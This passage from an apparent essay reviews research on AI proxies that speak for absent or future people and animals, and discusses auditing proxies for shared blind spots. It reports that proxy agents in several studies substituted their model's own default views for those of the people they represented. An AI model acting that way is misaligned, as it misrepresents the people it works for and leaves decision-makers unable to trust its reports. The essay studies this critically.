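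The letters had no detectable effect on what the parents supported or did. Support for a package of climate policies was almost the same in all three groups. Parents could also give a 50-cent bonus to a tree-planting charity, and the share who did was three or four percentage points higher among those who had read a letter. The margin of error ran from about two points lower to nearly ten points higher, so the study does not rule out a modest effect on donations. A letter from the parent's own child worked no better than one from a stranger, and both letters made a good climate outcome seem less likely to parents.

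Dropout also weakens the comparison. Of the 2,422 parents who passed the initial checks, nearly a third did not read both parts. Assuming the study split them evenly into three groups, about 82% finished the report, but only 64% finished the stranger's letter and 59% the child's. Parents who finished a letter may differ from those who finished the report, which would partly undo the random assignment.

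The two experiments suggest that giving someone a job in the negotiation may do more than making everyone feel concerned, but they differ in too many ways to prove it. The letters are still evidence against the hypothetical acceptance test's assumption that empathy will make a proxy want to help.

Knowing what future people want is a harder problem, as the EU Policy Lab found when it invited visitors to talk with four AI characters representing young EU citizens in 2040 and then asked which policies would help them. The visitors said they found it hard to design policies for people whose values they didn't know. They had their best discussions about invented objects from the characters' backpacks, because the objects left them room to speculate, whereas the characters sometimes gave answers that seemed too specific. Someone who will be 20 in 2040 is already about six, so we can at least wait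 and ask her what she wants, which we can't do with someone living a century from now.

### AI proxies for people who exist

Researchers have begun to test AI proxies because software can read every bill and follow every meeting, which a commissioner with limited time and staff cannot do. The tests have mostly involved proxies for living people who are absent.

Fulay and Roy (2025), in *The Empty Chair*, tried a proxy for absent people in a three-day assembly of 19 American students discussing how their university should cut its emissions. Their tool transcribed the conversation, invented three people whom the plans might affect, and wrote what each might think the students had missed. Several of these characters ran small businesses near the campus. The students then chose to ask an expert panel how the university's policies would affect such businesses, so the tool influenced the agenda.

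The researchers judged the tool by what students and facilitators thought of it. Most students found it useful and said it raised perspectives they had overlooked. But nobody asked a real shop owner whether the invented one had represented her well. One student warned that the tool could stifle diverse voices by "acting as a poor substitute" for the people themselves. This objection is particularly strong when those people live nearby and could have been invited.

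An AI proxy can try to do what people want or what is good for them. Fulay, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *From Delegates to Trustees*, compared these approaches using 100 invented American voters. As a delegate, a model predicted how each voter would vote on a policy. As a trustee, it scored how well the voter would fare after a yes and after a no. In one version it gave a score for each of six five-year periods, and a program combined the scores like this:

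U = u₀ + αu₁ + α²u₂ + α³u₃ + α⁴u₄ + α⁵u₅

Here u₀ is the score for the first five years and u₅ the score for the last five. Every period counts equally if α is 1, but the last counts 1/32 as much as the first if α is 0.5. A discount rate of 3% a year corresponds to an α of about 0.86. The trustee votes for the option with the higher total, so it needs a discount rate before it can represent anyone, but a future person may want to challenge that very rate. The calculation also stops after 30 years, so it would miss the dam's failure in 100 years even if α were 1.

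When the trustee gave more weight to the long term, its votes moved towards expert opinion on subjects such as vaccination and carbon emissions. But on disputed questions they moved towards the model's default view, the answer it gave when it wasn't asked to represent anyone. GPT-4o voted in line with its default view 63% of the time as a delegate and 83% as a trustee. Across the models, support for more immigration rose from 59% to 92%.

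This is a serious problem for proxies of future people, because future people can only be represented by a trustee. The better result on expert questions is also hard to interpret, because the models' default views already matched the experts' on all of those subjects. A trustee that drifted towards its own default would have appeared to do just as well.

In *HABERMOLT*, Low, Duys and colleagues (2026) gave each user of a public website an AI proxy that interviews her, keeps notes on her views and can then join debates without her. The proxies' opinions on the same question were more alike when they worked from their notes alone (average similarity 0.745, where 1 means identical) than when they first interviewed their users about it (0.649). In one debate, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same phrase.

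Some of the users may really have agreed, and the second figure comes from only 33 opinions. Still, Low and colleagues suspect that the agents expressed the model's own view instead of the user's. Longer notes did not make an agent's opinions more distinctive. Users could correct anything their agents wrote, but only 8 of 91 had revised an opinion. The rest may have been satisfied with the opinions or may never have looked at them.

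The largest test so far is *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026). In its main experiment, 746 Americans helped to divide budgets between AI safety priorities. They rated their satisfaction at 7.6 out of 10 when they joined a discussion with AI agents, 6.9 when they sent an agent to speak for them, and 6.1 when they gave their views to a single AI that decided alone. They generally thought their agents had represented them accurately, though one felt that hers had been "steamrolled".

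In a separate experiment with nearly 6,000 simulated discussions, the researchers measured how close each final budget came to what an agent's simulated client had asked for. If a client wants to split the money 40, 30, 20 and 10 and the group splits it evenly, the two budgets overlap by 80%. Agents pulled the result closer to their clients' wishes if they wrote longer messages, cooperated less or spoke later. Agents that ran on Claude Opus 5 had the most influence, and those that ran on Mistral Large had the least. A future person's proxy could therefore lose an argument because of a setting unrelated to her interests.

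Anthis and colleagues first asked agents to write policies in ordinary prose, but the simulated clients approved the policies so readily that every discussion ended as early as it could. This is a good reason not to treat a simulated person's approval as evidence that a proxy has done well.

### What each proxy was checked against

| Proxy | Whom it spoke for | What researchers checked it against |
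|---|---|---|
| Fulay and Roy's tool | invented local people | students' and facilitators' opinions |
| Delegates and trustees | invented voters | expert opinion and the model's default view |
| Habermolt | real users | other agents' opinions and users' corrections |
| Budget agents | real people and simulated clients | people's ratings and the clients' stated budgets |

The best of these checks rely on the person the proxy represents, who can say beforehand what she wants, rate the proxy's work afterwards, or correct it when it misrepresents her. People who don't exist yet can do none of this. If a company trained a proxy for future people until a panel of living judges approved of it, the proxy would learn what the living think future people ought to want.

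People living 100 years from now will be able to say whether a proxy represented them well in the decision to build a dam, but the state will have built it long before then. Their answers will also depend on the decision itself, because people who grow up beside a reservoir may come to love it, and without the dam different people would be alive.

Researchers could use the past to partly test how well a model predicts what future people will want. They could train a model only on texts written before 1926, ask it what people in 2026 would want, and compare its answers with what we do want. This might show whether such a model can predict lasting needs such as clean water, or only repeats the opinions of the 1920s. Success would be encouraging, but it wouldn't show that the next century will be equally predictable.

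Animals exist now, so scientists can check some claims about them. A biologist can measure whether trout survive in warmer water, and an experimenter can let hens choose between two kinds of floor. An AI proxy that got such facts wrong would fail the test. But the dam administrator lacks a figure for how much a trout's loss should count against a town's electricity, and trout cannot confirm one.

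Tran, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Probing More-Than-Human Representation in Crisis Resilience Planning*, showed a talking AI koala to 15 researchers who study how people use technology. The koala answered questions about bushfires, using information from interviews with specialists. Participants asked where its knowledge came from and how anyone could check its claims. Some found it more like a teacher than an advocate, and others doubted that a single koala could speak for several species. Participants also disliked its American accent. If a ranger had presented the same facts, it would at least have been clear that a human was interpreting them.

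### A proxy built on the administrator's own model

A government that already runs an AI administrator might find it cheap to build a proxy on the same model, but that proxy could tend to miss whatever the administrator misses.

Suppose 1,000 projects would each cause a serious harm, and the administrator misses 200 of them. A proxy that also misses one harm in five, but makes its mistakes independently, would catch 160 of those 200, while one that misses exactly the same harms would catch none. Real cases would probably fall in between. A proxy that misses a harm also adds to the danger, because a minister may take its silence as a second opinion in favour of the project.

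Errors about weights would be even harder to notice. If a model has learned from thousands of government reports that 3% is a normal discount rate, it may apply that rate when acting as an administrator and accept it when acting as a proxy. In the trustee experiment, the models fell back on their own views when they had to judge what was good for someone else, so this worry is not only theoretical.

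Using a different company's model should help, but perhaps less than hoped. Some Habermolt users connected their own agents, which probably ran on a wider range of models, but these agents' opinions were as alike as those of the site's own agents, with an average similarity of 0.747. Models from different companies learn from much of the same text, so they may share many blind spots. Human commissioners also share assumptions with the governments that appoint them, but Shoham and Fülöp both annoyed people in power, which at least suggests they disagreed with them.

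An auditor could test for shared errors by planting some. She might take 20 old plans for dams, delete any mention of downstream farmers from half of them, and count how many of the omissions the proxy catches. If it misses most of them, the government shouldn't rely on it to find real ones. A perfect score would be useful evidence, but only about the kinds of mistakes the auditor had thought of.
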